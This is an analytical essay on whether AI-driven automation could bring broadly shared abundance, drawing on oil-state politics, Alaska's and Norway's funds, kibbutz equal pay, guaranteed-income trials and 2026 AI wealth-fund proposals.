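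The rent earned by scarce computers might not last. In one simulation, a fixed stock of computers became so productive that its rent fell from 64 to almost nothing. In another, rent rose from 446 to 607 because there was a strict limit on how much the computers could produce. The owners of AI data centres might therefore get very rich for a time and then lose their advantage, while the owners of the best urban land would be more likely to keep theirs.

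The exact formula relies on the strong assumptions that everyone has the same b and g and that companies compete so hard that they pass every saving on to customers. A monopoly could keep the automated good expensive. The formula also assumes that the supply of the fixed good can't change, whereas high rents in an actual city would encourage developers to build upwards and some residents to leave. The model leaves out the job market, so it can't show what happens to a tenant who loses a job in the same year that the rent goes up. That combination would threaten basic abundance most directly, since cheap automated goods can't replace housing.

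### Jobs, wages and wealth so far

The Congressional Research Service found no widespread disruption to American jobs as of July 2026, but this doesn't rule out a small effect. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models AI's effect on the economy from 2026 to 2030 in three scenarios: modest, substantial and extreme. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030 and raises unemployment by about a tenth of a percentage point. National unemployment changes by more than that in an ordinary year for other reasons, so it would be hard to tell the modest scenario from no effect using official figures.

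The labour share of income has fallen somewhat. According to Trammell and Patel, the capital share in rich countries has historically stayed between 20 and 40 per cent. It recently reached 44 per cent in American businesses outside farming, which leaves about 56 per cent for workers. The capital share across the whole economy is lower and has changed less. The labour share began falling well before current AI systems existed, so AI can't explain much of the decline.

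Wages have risen over the long run anyway. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that the falling labour share accounted for 16 per cent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. For a given amount of capital per worker, wages are highest at a particular labour share. The paper estimates that the United States and eleven other industrialised countries are all still above that share, so more automation should raise their average wages for now. In Korinek and Suh's table, these countries are still above the 70 per cent row. But nobody knows how far above it they are, and rising wages don't show whether a fall is close or decades away.

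In 2023, the richest 1 per cent of Americans owned 54 per cent of the public company shares held by households, and the poorer half owned 1 per cent. Suppose automation added $10 trillion a year to company profits, about a third of what the American economy now produces, and companies paid it all out to these shareholders. People in the richest 1 per cent would receive an average of about $1.6 million each a year, and people in the poorer half about $600.

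## Oil wealth and political power: Alaska, Norway and the Gulf states

Shareholders and people living on public payments would both depend on the government to keep enforcing their claims. Some governments already depend on wealth that few people work to produce. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, employs about 75,000 people in a country of about 35 million, yet oil brings in well over half of the government's revenue. These states offer evidence on whether people without wages get a secure claim on the output (assumption 3) and whether political power stays widely spread (assumption 4).

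### Governments that don't need taxpayers

Suppose a king needs £10 billion a year to run the country. If the money comes from five million taxpayers, he needs them to prosper, declare their earnings and stay in the country. If they refuse to pay until they get a parliament, he has a reason to negotiate. But if the money comes from an oil terminal, a tax strike doesn't reduce his revenue, so it gives him no such reason.

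Political scientists use the term rentier state for a state financed by income from a resource it controls rather than by taxes on its people's work. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested three ways in which oil might keep such a government in power. The government could keep taxes low and hand out jobs and favours, so that fewer people demand a say. It could spend the money on police and soldiers. Or growth based on oil might fail to bring the social changes that usually help democracy develop.

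### Does oil hinder democracy?

Using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997, Ross found that oil exports were associated with authoritarian rule, and not only in the Middle East. Exports of other minerals were too, but exports of other commodities were not. That fits the theory, since a government can take over one copper mine much more easily than a hundred thousand coffee farms.

But a correlation like this could mislead. A repressive government may scare off every industry except oil, so that repression causes the dependence on oil. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to rule out such explanations with data going back to 1800. They compared each country with itself at different times, so that lasting differences between countries, such as their colonial history, couldn't produce the result. They found no sign that oil or minerals held democracy back. They judged that 45 of 53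 countries that relied on natural resources had either benefited politically or been unaffected.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis on the same data and found that the link between oil and democracy depends on the period. No country produced oil between 1800 and 1860, and as late as 1949 only four produced more than $100 worth per person a year. From 1940 to 1980, countries above that level became democratic at almost exactly the same rate as the rest. After 1980, countries below it became democratic at more than twice the rate of those above it, and at five times the rate when the cut-off was $500 per person.

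Andersen and Ross also objected that the verdict on the 53 countries was reached without comparing them to countries without oil. Most of the 53 had become more democratic over time, but countries without oil had done so faster.

They attribute the change around 1980 to a shift in who received the oil income. Until the late 1960s, seven Western companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. In the 1970s, governments nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on the companies, and the money went to the rulers. This is good evidence for the rentier theory, because these countries had oil all along but democracy suffered only once their governments collected the income.

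Countries have also tended to become more democratic after their oil production peaked. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries past their peak year. Fifteen years after the peak, their scores on a democracy index had risen by about 9 percentage points relative to the trend among oil producers. The gain was about 13 points for countries whose production peaked after 1980. Across the 36 countries, government revenue fell, protests for democracy became more common and elections became more competitive. But the countries remained much less democratic than those without oil, and some other event around the same time could have contributed to the gains.

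Averages also hide large differences between countries. In *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, Masi and Ricciuti (2019) compared each of 12 countries with a statistical composite of similar countries that had not had an oil boom. They made the comparison after each country's oil discoveries had peaked, which usually happens well before production peaks. On average, the 12 countries ended up 8 per cent less democratic than their composites. India and Colombia, which were already quite democratic, showed no significant change. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) likewise found signs of a curse in 100 developing countries when they did not account for the institutions each country already had.

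The cleanest test comes from Brazil, where a formula divides offshore oil royalties among municipalities according to geography, population and the oil price. Mayors can't influence any of these, so the windfalls are close to random. *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) compares about 950 municipalities and finds that extra royalties helped incumbents win re-election mainly where courts, auditors and councils were weak. In those places, incumbents hired more public employees and spent more on their campaigns. This is strong evidence about mayors, but much weaker evidence about whether oil wealth helps rulers abolish elections.

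Together, the studies are fairly good evidence that oil money in a government's hands has helped autocrats survive since about 1980, but much weaker evidence that it destroys established democracies. This is reassuring, since most of the leading AI companies are in an established democracy. However, the democracies studied all still needed their people's work.

### Norway: rules before riches

When companies struck oil in the Norwegian part of the North Sea in 1969, Norway had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905. Its civil service was effective, had little corruption and was closely watched by the press. Norway was also rich enough not to need the oil money in a hurry, a point that Bhavnani and colleagues take from the political scientist Terry Karl.

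Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78 per cent and owns large stakes in the fields. It puts its oil income into a public wealth fund, which parliament created in 1990 and which invests only abroad. In 2025 the fund passed 20 trillion kroner, or about $2 trillion. That is roughly $350,000 for each of the country's 5.6 million people.

Under a 2001 rule, Norwegian governments may on average spend only the expected return, after inflation, of the country's oil fund. Parliament first estimated this return at 4 per cent a year and lowered the estimate to 3 per cent in 2017. Three per cent of the fund's 20 trillion kroner is 600 billion kroner, or a little over $10,000 per person. If the estimate is right, the country can spend that much every year without shrinking the fund. The rule is a political agreement that governments can bend, and they spent more than 3 per cent during the pandemic.

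Norway's oil fund doesn't send cheques to citizens. Its money pays for about a quarter of the national budget, including hospitals, schools and pensions, so voters decide at each election how to use it. Norwegians also still pay high taxes, and most adults have jobs. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can handle a huge unearned income honestly while its people pay taxes, but not what would happen if they stopped.

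Few countries could copy Norway's starting point, but they may not need to. Timor-Leste became independent in 2002 after a violent occupation and had little time to build institutions. It is one of the world's most oil-dependent countries, yet Schmoll and Swenson (2023) treat it as a success in *Avoiding the Political Resource Curse*. Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* finds that a very large oil discovery has not transformed Guyana's politics as the resource curse theory predicts.

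### The Gulf: comfort without a vote

Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Oman come closer to what an automated rentier state might look like. Their citizens typically get free schooling and health care, cheap energy and a good chance of a government job, and pay no tax on their wages. Most have almost no say in who governs them. Kuwait was a partial exception. Its elected parliament could question ministers and block laws until May 2024, when the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

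Autocrats with similar resource income can differ widely in how much of it they share, as Oman and Equatorial Guinea show. Both countries had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, and most people lived in abject poverty while the president's circle kept the money.

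The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that rulers share oil wealth when they fear revolt. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during a rebellion and spent heavily on public services. In 2011, as uprisings spread across the Arab world, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits, but he did not introduce an elected parliament.

The benefits also go mainly to citizens. Migrants are more than half the population of the six Gulf states and nearly nine in ten people in Qatar and the Emirates. They work in construction, in private homes and in many of the hospitals. They can't vote and can rarely become citizens, and under the kafala sponsorship system their right to stay has traditionally depended on their employer. Several states have loosened the system, but a Nepali construction worker in Qatar still has no right to a share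 of the country's gas wealth.

Robots could do that worker's job without being exploited, at least if they have no interests to harm. The citizens might hardly notice the change. But migrants in the Gulf send home more than $100 billion a year, and their families in Nepal, India and Egypt would lose that income without gaining a share in the robots. A country can reach basic abundance for its own citizens while making poorer countries worse off.

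### Alaska: a dividend that voters couldn't protect

Alaska has both oil and free elections. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund, which held more than $80 billion in 2025. Politicians may spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. Jay Hammond, then governor, wanted everyone to receive a dividend, partly to give voters a personal reason to guard the fund.

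The state has paid a dividend every year since 1982 to nearly everyone who has lived there for a full calendar year, including children. A law sets out the formula:

1. Add up the fund's net income over the past five years.
2. Take 21 per cent of the total.
3. Divide half of that equally among the eligible residents.

If the Alaska Permanent Fund earned $20 billion over five years, its dividend formula would take 21 per cent of that, or $4.2 billion, and pay out half. Shared among 600,000 people, the $2.1 billion would give each person $3,500. That isn't enough to live on, and the dividend seems to have had little effect on total employment.

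For more than thirty years the state followed the formula. In a 1999 advisory vote, more than four in five voters opposed spending some of the fund's earnings on government. The oil price collapsed in 2014, and Alaska had no income tax or state sales tax to fall back on. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half the money for the dividend, so each person got $1,022 instead of about $2,050. A state senator, Bill Wielechowski, sued. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the legislature has to approve the dividend every year, like any other spending, regardless of the formula.

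Alaskans have fought over the dividend every year since. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 by promising full dividends, then tried to pay for them with deep cuts to the state university and other services. The cuts set off a campaign to remove him from office. The legislature paid $1,606 in 2019, well below the formula. High oil prices allowed a record $3,284 in 2022, including a one-off payment for energy costs, but the 2025 dividend was $1,000, when the formula would have given about $3,800. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, when consumer prices were less than a third of what they are now.

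Alaskans could still vote, and some of them preferred smaller dividends to worse schools. But cutting dividends took a larger share of income from poorer residents. Losing $1,000 takes 5 per cent of a $20,000 income and half of one per cent of a $200,000 income. An income tax would have fallen more heavily on the higher earner. The state house passed one in 2017, but the senate rejected it.

Alaska's constitution protects the state's oil fund but not the dividend paid to residents. People who hope to live on a dividend from AI would need the payment itself to be protected. Writing it into a constitution would help, but may not be enough, since Kuwait's constitution didn't stop the emir from suspending parliament.

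### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AI could harm every country the way oil has harmed some. They say governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money, as taxpayers and employees, and because they can threaten the powerful by voting or revolting. A government builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. If machines did the work, the government could tax the companies that owned them instead, and building schools would no longer increase its revenue.

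Drago and Laine argue that even if parents always want human teachers, teachers will have jobs only if somebody has the money and a reason to run the school. They also propose treating growth in the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on AI companies as a warning sign. Taxes on all companies supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while by their figures oil supplied about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies reached a similar share elsewhere, governments would have much less reason to care how their people were doing.

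This argument alone covers only the first of the two reasons, because politicians in a democracy would still need people's votes, as they need pensioners' votes now. Drago and Laine reply that countries compete, and that if one taxes its AI industry to support its people, a rival that doesn't may overtake it.

That pressure could be real, but a generous country could resist it for a while. Suppose two automated economies of equal size can double every year if they reinvest everything, but one spends a tenth of its output on its people and grows a tenth more slowly. After ten years, the generous economy would be 512 times its original size and the other 1,024 times. The generous country's people could be extremely well off, but its neighbour might have twice the army. Countries could live with that gap if they trusted each other or had binding agreements, but probably not if they were preparing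 for war.

Drago and Laine think that societies tend to follow economic incentives in the long run, though they don't claim that incentives settle everything. In one of their examples, from ancient warfare, bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could have bronze weapons, and that elite ruled. Iron was common enough to arm many ordinary men, and power and wealth then spread more widely. Drago and Laine want people to build AI that works more like iron, which helps individuals do things for themselves and gives everyone a system that serves them personally.

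### Can people keep power without working?

Trammell and Patel think it is hopeless to try to keep human labour necessary for ever, because replacing it would become more and more profitable. But they think democracy could survive when it is no longer necessary. In their view, power can come from being "necessary for production" or "sufficient for destruction". A government has to listen to people who can cause enough trouble, even if nobody needs them to work. They compare this shift to people going to the gym once work no longer kept them fit.

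They also expect redistribution to become easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn to encourage them to work hard and start businesses. If machines did both, that reason for low taxes would disappear. Voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

The argument is weakest on what kind of trouble people would cause. Trammell and Patel give the example of a worker who threatens to release a virus, which is illegal and horrifying, and they hope for something milder. One objection came in a comment from a reader who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how states might stop needing people for taxes, security and law. The reader argued that a virus would do far more harm to people than to a state run by machines. A government that feared such attacks might also decide that a large, free population was too dangerous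 to tolerate.

Oman supports part of Trammell and Patel's case. The threat of revolt got Omanis clinics and schools even though they had become no more useful to the oil industry, but it did not get them the power to choose their government. Drago and Laine also doubt that such bargains last, because a ruler who has used public spending to prevent revolt can go back to repression, and drones and automated surveillance would make that easier. The ability to disrupt might therefore secure people's income for a time, but not their political power.

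### How AI differs from an oil field

The most dangerous difference between oil and AI is that AI could replace the people who enforce a government's orders. In late 1978 striking oil workers cut Iran's exports to almost nothing, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral and the monarchy fell. The shah had enormous oil revenue but still needed drillers and soldiers. If obedient robots did both jobs, a ruler would not face a strike or a mutiny.

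Oil also runs out. Andersen and colleagues found that oil states became more democratic as production fell, and the prospect of decline is one reason Saudi Arabia is trying to build other industries and has brought more women into work. Income from AI might keep growing, so people couldn't count on a similar decline to make their governments more democratic.

Taxing AI may be harder as well. Norway can tax oil profits at 78 per cent because the oil is under Norwegian waters, but owners of robots and data centres can build the next ones elsewhere. In an example from Trammell and Patel, an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If capital earns 5 per cent a year and the investor puts all the returns into the other country, that country will hold twice as much of the capital as the first in around a decade. At the 100 per cent returns that full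 automation might bring, it takes a year or less. International agreement on taxes would solve this, but a country that attracted most of the world's machines could ignore other countries without losing much.

Other differences favour democracy. Many oil states were already dictatorships, or had only recently become independent, when the money arrived. The United States and Europe already have elections, courts and tax offices, and the Brazilian evidence suggests that such checks matter. Several competing companies make advanced AI, whereas in most oil states one government-owned company controls the oil. To get the AI companies' money, governments would have to pass tax laws in public, though the companies might use their wealth to influence those laws.

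Ordinary people can also use AI directly. A family can't use crude oil without a refinery, but an AI model can help a tenant challenge an eviction or a journalist read a thousand pages of government contracts. This helps only if people can get a good model that they, and not the government, control. AI might also produce far more than the $8,000 per person that Oman had to share, in which case supporting everyone would cost the owners a much smaller part of their income.

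The danger to an established democracy would probably become serious once machines could replace its police and soldiers, even if most people still had jobs. Rules about who may command those machines would be easier to pass while the government still needed human officers to carry out its orders. Norway similarly acted early, passing the law that created its oil fund six years before the first deposit.

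## Work and effort when income is guaranteed: the kibbutz and the cash trials

Even if a government protects people's income from AI, people who no longer have to earn a living might do very little for one another, or spend their time competing for status. Assumption 6 is that they would mostly contribute and cooperate. Until machines can do every job, people will have to do the rest, and even under full automation they would need to bring up children, sit on juries and settle disputes with their neighbours. The longest-running evidence on whether people work without extra pay comes from the kibbutzim, where for most of a century members received the same however hard they worked.

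### Equal pay on the kibbutz

Jewish immigrants founded the first kibbutz, Degania, near the Sea of Galilee in 1910, and settlers set up most of the others in the 1930s and 1940s. Members owned everything in common and ate together in a dining hall, and for decades their children slept in children's houses. The kibbutz gave out food, clothes and travel according to need. Members with outside jobs pooled their salaries, so the financial reward for ability and effort was close to zero, as a Cato Institute research brief notes.

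A century after Degania began, about 120,000 people still belonged to 268 kibbutzim, according to the economist Ran Abramitzky, and for many years their living standards were above the Israeli average. The kibbutzim lasted even though economists would expect equal sharing to make the most productive members leave for better pay, attract unproductive people, and tempt everyone to slack off.

In four censuses between 1961 and 1995, kibbutz members also reported longer working weeks than other Israeli Jews, in both towns and villages. But hours are easier for other people to see than effort. In a 2005 survey, members of kibbutzim that still had equal pay rated the work ethic around them lower than did members of kibbutzim that had given it up, even when the kibbutzim were about equally rich. Members with equal pay also rated the social atmosphere and cultural life higher. Equal pay may therefore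 have reduced effort somewhat and made people friendlier, although the kibbutzim that kept it may have been different to begin with.

Members kept one another working mainly by watching and gossiping. The average kibbutz had 440 members, who lived and worked together, and anyone picking oranges could count the bags the next person had filled. A veteran of Degania remembered a man who had shirked. Nobody said a word to him, but the atmosphere around him in the dining hall that evening was so bad that he left the next morning. Members who worked hard could win respected posts such as treasurer or farm manager, much as reputation rewards effort in Saadia's account of the Federation. Both the social pressure and the rewards depended on everyone knowing everyone, which is impossible in a country of 50 million people.

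The kibbutzim also chose whom to admit. Applicants lived there for a year or two before the members voted on them, and from the mid-1980s a central office turned away people with especially little education or skill. Abramitzky, quoted in The Forward's *Why the Idea of an Egalitarian Kibbutz Was Always a Myth*, calls it legitimate to ask whether refusing weak applicants fits the ideal of mutual aid. A national income scheme would have to cover everyone, including people a kibbutz would have rejected.

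Leaving a kibbutz was financially hard. Departing members got a modest sum, and their parents had no property to pass on to them. For a long time the kibbutz also discouraged higher education, and when it began to allow degrees, it favored subjects such as agronomy over law, which would have been more useful in Tel Aviv. Even so, 343 of the 1,577 working-age members in Abramitzky's sample left between 1983 and 1995, and the educated and skilled were the most likely to go.

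Many of the others stayed because they believed in the cause. Kibbutzim in the more socialist of the two main federations were almost 20 percentage points more likely to keep equal pay when times got hard. But the founders had chosen this life, while their grandchildren were born into it, and each generation was less committed than the one before.

### Debt, and why rich kibbutzim stayed equal

In the early 1980s, Israeli inflation was so high that borrowing cost very little, and many kibbutzim took out large loans for houses and factories. When the government raised interest rates to stop the inflation, these kibbutzim couldn't repay them. Banks wrote off or rescheduled some of the debt, but living standards fell in many kibbutzim. A high-tech boom in the 1990s increased what a talented member could earn in the city.

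From 1998, many kibbutzim began to pay members partly according to what they earned. By 2004, only about 15 per cent still had full equal sharing. Most had switched to a "safety net", in which members keep some of their earnings and share the rest, and even Degania gave up full equality. These kibbutzim still redistributed more than Israel as a whole.

The debt crisis hit some kibbutzim much harder than others, which let Abramitzky study the effect of wealth. In *The Limits of Equality* (2008), he found that members of richer kibbutzim were less likely to leave and that these communities kept a higher degree of equality. A made-up example shows why. Suppose each member's equal share of the wages is 20,000 a year, and the commonly owned factories and orchards add 15,000. An engineer who could earn 30,000 in Tel Aviv does better by staying. If debt payments swallow the 15,000, the engineer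 does better by going. (Badly run kibbutzim may have lost their members' trust as well as their money, so wealth might not explain the whole difference.)

This is partly encouraging for an abundant society. If most income came from commonly owned machines, talented people would gain little by leaving, and under full automation they could earn hardly any wages elsewhere. But wealth held the kibbutz together because members owned it jointly and couldn't take it with them. In an automated economy, the people with the most to gain from leaving would be the private owners of machines, who could move much of their capital abroad.

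Timing mattered too, because the founders agreed to share when they were young, had similar prospects and didn't know who would prosper. Malaria could keep half the workforce in bed on a given day, so sharing equally was sensible insurance. People now may be in a similar position with AI, since few know whose job will go first or whose investments will soar. They might find it easier to agree on sharing today than after it becomes clear who has gained most.

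### Four cash programmes

Kibbutz members had mostly signed up to an ideal, or grown up with one. Cash programmes offer evidence about people who haven't. Guaranteed income, in a definition that Corinth and Mayhew (2026) take from the Stanford Basic Income Lab, means any regular cash payment without conditions. Researchers have studied four well-known examples:

| Place | Who gets the money | Payment | Length | Change in work |
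|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Illinois | 1,000 people on low incomes, aged 21 to 40 | $1,000 a month | 3 years | Employment down 4.1 percentage points, 1 to 2 fewer hours a week |
| Germany | 107 people living alone, aged 21 to 40 | €1,200 a month | 3 years | No clear change in employment, about 1.3 fewer hours a week |
| Rural Kenya | Every adult in 44 villages | $0.75 a day | 12 years | No overall change after about 2 years |
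| Alaska | Nearly every resident | About $2,000 a year | Since 1982 | No change in employment, part-time work up 1.8 points |

The American trial, run with the research organisation OpenResearch, grew out of Altman's belief that AI may make some form of basic income necessary, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. The payments raised the average recipient's household income by 40 per cent. A comparison group of 2,000 people, chosen at random from the same pool, got $50 a month.

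*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) reports that recipients earned about $1,800 a year less than the comparison group, and that recipients and their partners cut their working hours by about the same amount. For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by roughly 28 cents.

People who worked less mostly used the time for leisure. They didn't spend measurably more of it on childcare or looking for work, and they didn't end up in better jobs. They showed more interest in starting a business but weren't significantly more likely to start one. Supporters of basic income had hoped for improvements in all these areas, so the trial is a disappointment for anyone who expects free time to turn into study and enterprise, but not for those who, like Keynes, hoped people would have more leisure.

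The size of the effect is uncertain. Employment fell by 2.3 percentage points according to recipients' own answers, and by 6.6 according to employers' reports to state agencies, which miss some casual work. The preferred estimate of 4.1 points combines the two. This is a moderate effect from a moderate payment of $1,000 a month. If the effect grew in proportion, $5,000 a month would cut working hours by about a quarter, but nobody has tried paying that much.

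The German recipients won their places in a lottery with more than 2 million entrants, and some 140,000 private donors paid for the study, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) compared 107 recipients with 1,580 people who didn't get the money. It found no effect on employment, a small shift towards part-time work that could be due to chance, and a slightly larger share of recipients in training or education.

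The German and American results are compatible. With only 107 recipients, the German trial can't rule out a fall in employment of up to 5 percentage points, which is more than the American estimate. The reductions in hours are also nearly the same.

In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly pays every adult in the chosen villages, in an area where 85 per cent of households had gone hungry in the previous year. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, report that after about two years people were working as much as before, but had moved from wage labour on farms to working for themselves. The number of businesses outside farming rose by 25 per cent, and their net revenues nearly doubled. Recipients were also less depressed. The money gave these people a chance to buy stock for a shop, but it did not free them from need. The trial therefore shows that cash doesn't make very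 poor people idle, but not what rich people would do with more.

Alaska's dividend brings an average household about $3,900 a year, according to Peck (2023), *When Governments Send Money, Do People Still Work?* Nearly everybody gets it, so researchers have no comparison group inside the state. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) therefore compares Alaska with a weighted mix of other states. Employment didn't change, but part-time work rose by 17 per cent.

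They suggest that two effects cancelled out. Some Alaskans probably worked less because they had the money, but others spent it in shops and restaurants, which then needed more staff. Employment held up better in local services than in industries that sell outside the state, which fits this explanation. Extra spending probably created work in the Kenyan villages in the same way. It wouldn't in a fully automated economy, because businesses would meet the extra demand with machines instead of staff.

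### If everyone were paid for life

A payment to everyone might affect rents, though a payment to a thousand people scattered across two states doesn't. The Kenyan villages are the best place to look for this effect, since every adult there got the money. Banerjee and colleagues found no clear rise in the prices of ordinary goods, but wages for farm and building work went up. The value that households put on their land rose by more than all the cash they had received. Some of this increase reflects new buildings and other improvements, and some probably reflects a belief that the land would now sell for more. The pattern resembles the earlier rent example, in which cheap goods push up the price of things nobody can make. Most of the villagers owned land, however, so they shared in the gain, which city tenants wouldn't.

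None of the trials taxed people to pay for the money they received. Donors and research funders could cover €1,200 a month for 107 Germans, but $1,000 a month for every American adult would cost over $3 trillion a year, about a tenth of what the country produces. Today much of that would have to come from taxes on wages, which could discourage work further.

If everyone had a guaranteed income, social norms and wages could both change, so people might work less or more than the trials suggest. A trial recipient in Dallas who quits work has friends who are still at the office on weekday afternoons. If those friends had the same income and were also free, time off would be more fun and less embarrassing, and more people might take it. Employers short of staff might then raise pay, which would draw some of them back. A trial with a few hundred recipients can't measure either effect.

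People who win a place in a trial also gain income relative to their neighbours. Any satisfaction they get from that would disappear once the neighbours received the same payment. Other benefits, such as not worrying about the electricity bill, would remain.

Temporary payments raise a further problem, because a sensible person doesn't give up a career for three years of money. In the American trial, the gap in employment between recipients and the comparison group grew over time but narrowed towards the end, when recipients were doing more to look for jobs. How people use a payment evidently depends on how long they expect it to last. The Kenyan trial tested this directly by giving a second group of villages the same monthly payments for only two years. At the time of the survey, both groups had received about the same amount, but only one could expect another ten years of income. Adults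 in that group were much more likely to have joined savings clubs. They also seem to have started more businesses, though that difference was only borderline statistically significant.

Even a twelve-year trial is too short to raise a generation that has never lived without a guaranteed income. The kibbutzim raised several. Equal sharing there would have looked like a clear success after the founders' first ten years, but commitment to it weakened over decades.

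### What to do all day

Kibbutz members had jobs, and so did most of the people in the cash trials. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks how people could live well if nobody needed them to do anything. He imagines a "solved world", where technology is about as good as it can ever be and society is well run.

He distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which people lose their jobs to machines, from deep redundancy. In shallow redundancy, a former baker could still grow tomatoes, keep fit and teach a child to read. In deep redundancy, these activities lose their practical point too, because a machine grows better tomatoes, a pill keeps the body fit and an artificial tutor gets better results. People could even alter their own mental states directly, for example by switching off boredom.

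Bostrom doesn't think that would settle the matter, because feeling interested is different from doing something interesting. With the right adjustment, somebody might be fascinated by counting blades of grass for a thousand years. He proposes five things that could still make life in a solved world good:

- Pleasure, which could be far greater than anything people feel now.
- Rich experience, such as appreciating beauty or understanding something difficult.
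- Activity that people value for its own sake and not for what it produces.
- Artificial purposes, or goals that people take on for the sake of pursuing them. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but then it wouldn't be golf.
- Ties to other people and to traditions, which can make it matter who does something.

Artificial purposes can hold people for years, as when they train for marathons that nobody needs them to run, though a golfer may still give up when the game gets dull. Purposes based on social ties are sturdier because a machine can't always take a person's place. A bride may want to hear her father's wedding speech even if a robot could write a better one. These purposes also give people a reason to cooperate, while games can feed rivalry as well as friendship. Some purposes would still be lost in a solved world, where a doctor who lives to cure the sick would have no patients.

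Basic abundance would bring only shallow redundancy, in which people might lose their jobs but would still have other things to do, such as growing tomatoes. Some of the evidence on shallow redundancy is bleak. In the early 1930s, the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had far more time to read, yet they borrowed about half as many library books as before. Jahoda later argued that, besides providing pay, a job structures the day, brings people into contact with others, gives them a shared purpose and a position in society, and keeps them active.

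The people of Marienthal were also very poor, which could explain much of their despair. The German pilot shows how money affects people who keep their jobs. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025, updated March 2026) reports that recipients felt a stronger sense of purpose, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Their mental health and satisfaction with life improved even more. They spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends and gave away 7 to 8 per cent of the money, a small sign that security makes people generous. About nine-tenths of the overall gain in well-being remained up to 18 months after the payments stopped.

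The American recipients also felt better in the first year, but the improvement then vanished. Bohmann and colleagues suggest this was because the American payments had to support an average household of about three people, while each German recipient lived alone and could decide how to spend the whole sum. Germany's health insurance and stronger safety net may also have helped. If they are right, a guaranteed income helps people most when it is large enough to give them choices and they don't have to worry about medical bills.

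Retired people are the largest group who live without jobs, and most of them manage well, as the British surveys that Crafts used suggest. In 2014, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in German survey data that unemployed people became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, although their days had hardly changed. Life satisfaction changed little among people who retired from a job. The most likely explanation is that nobody expects a pensioner to work, so being without a job stops feeling like a failure. If so, a society in which hardly anyone worked might feel more like retirement than unemployment.

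The rich are harder to learn from because many of them keep working. A 2020 study of Dutch millionaires by Paul Smeets and colleagues found that they had about as much leisure as other people but spent more of it on things like exercise and volunteering, and less watching television. Many millionaires were energetic before they got rich, so their habits may be a poor guide to what everybody else would do. Bohmann and colleagues note that most studies of lottery winners find that they become more satisfied with life, though the effects on mental health are mixed.

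A pensioner can also look back on a career, which a twenty-year-old in an automated economy might never have. The kibbutz offers a hint about young people. Abramitzky and the economist Victor Lavy found that high-school students got better grades and dropped out less after their kibbutz moved away from equal pay, so some teenagers evidently work harder at school when money depends on it. But even under equal pay, kibbutz members averaged more years of schooling than comparable Israelis elsewhere, and almost all finished high school.

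## Sharing AI's profits: the public wealth fund proposals of 2026

None of the cash trials had to fund payments to a whole country for life. In 2026, American politicians and AI companies proposed several ways to raise that money, most of them involving a public wealth fund like those of Norway and Alaska. Such a fund would be a direct attempt to meet assumption 3, that people without wages have a secure claim on what the machines produce. It would have to pay people enough to live on and keep paying them after a change of government.

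The idea predates the present boom. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits for the benefit of humanity. Profits would count as extraordinary at roughly 1 per cent of the world's output, which is now over $1 trillion a year and several times what any company has ever earned. Part of the appeal was that companies could easily promise money they didn't expect to have, but the plan relied on them volunteering.

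### The competing plans

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposes a public wealth fund in which every citizen would have a stake. The fund would own shares in companies that make AI and companies that use it, and could pay its returns straight to citizens. Gardels points out in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that the paper leaves open where the first money would come from. According to Angelo (2026), in *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess*, the paper also suggests shifting taxes from wages to capital, for example by raising taxes on company profits and rich people's capital gains. The paper calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

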